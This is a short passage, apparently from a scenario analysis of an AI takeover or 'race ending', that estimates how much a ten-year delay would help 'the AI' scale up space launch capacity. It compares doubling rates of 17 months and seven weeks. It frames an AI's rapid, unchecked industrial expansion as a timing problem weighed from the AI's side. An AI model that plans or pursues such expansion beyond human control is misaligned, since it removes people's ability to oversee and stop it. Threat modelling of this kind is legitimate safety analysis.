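A later start would leave the AI with a larger launch industry. If yearly payload doubled every 17 months in the meantime, a ten-year delay would supply about seven of the 28 doublings. But at the race ending's pace of one doubling every seven weeks, this would save the AI less than a year.
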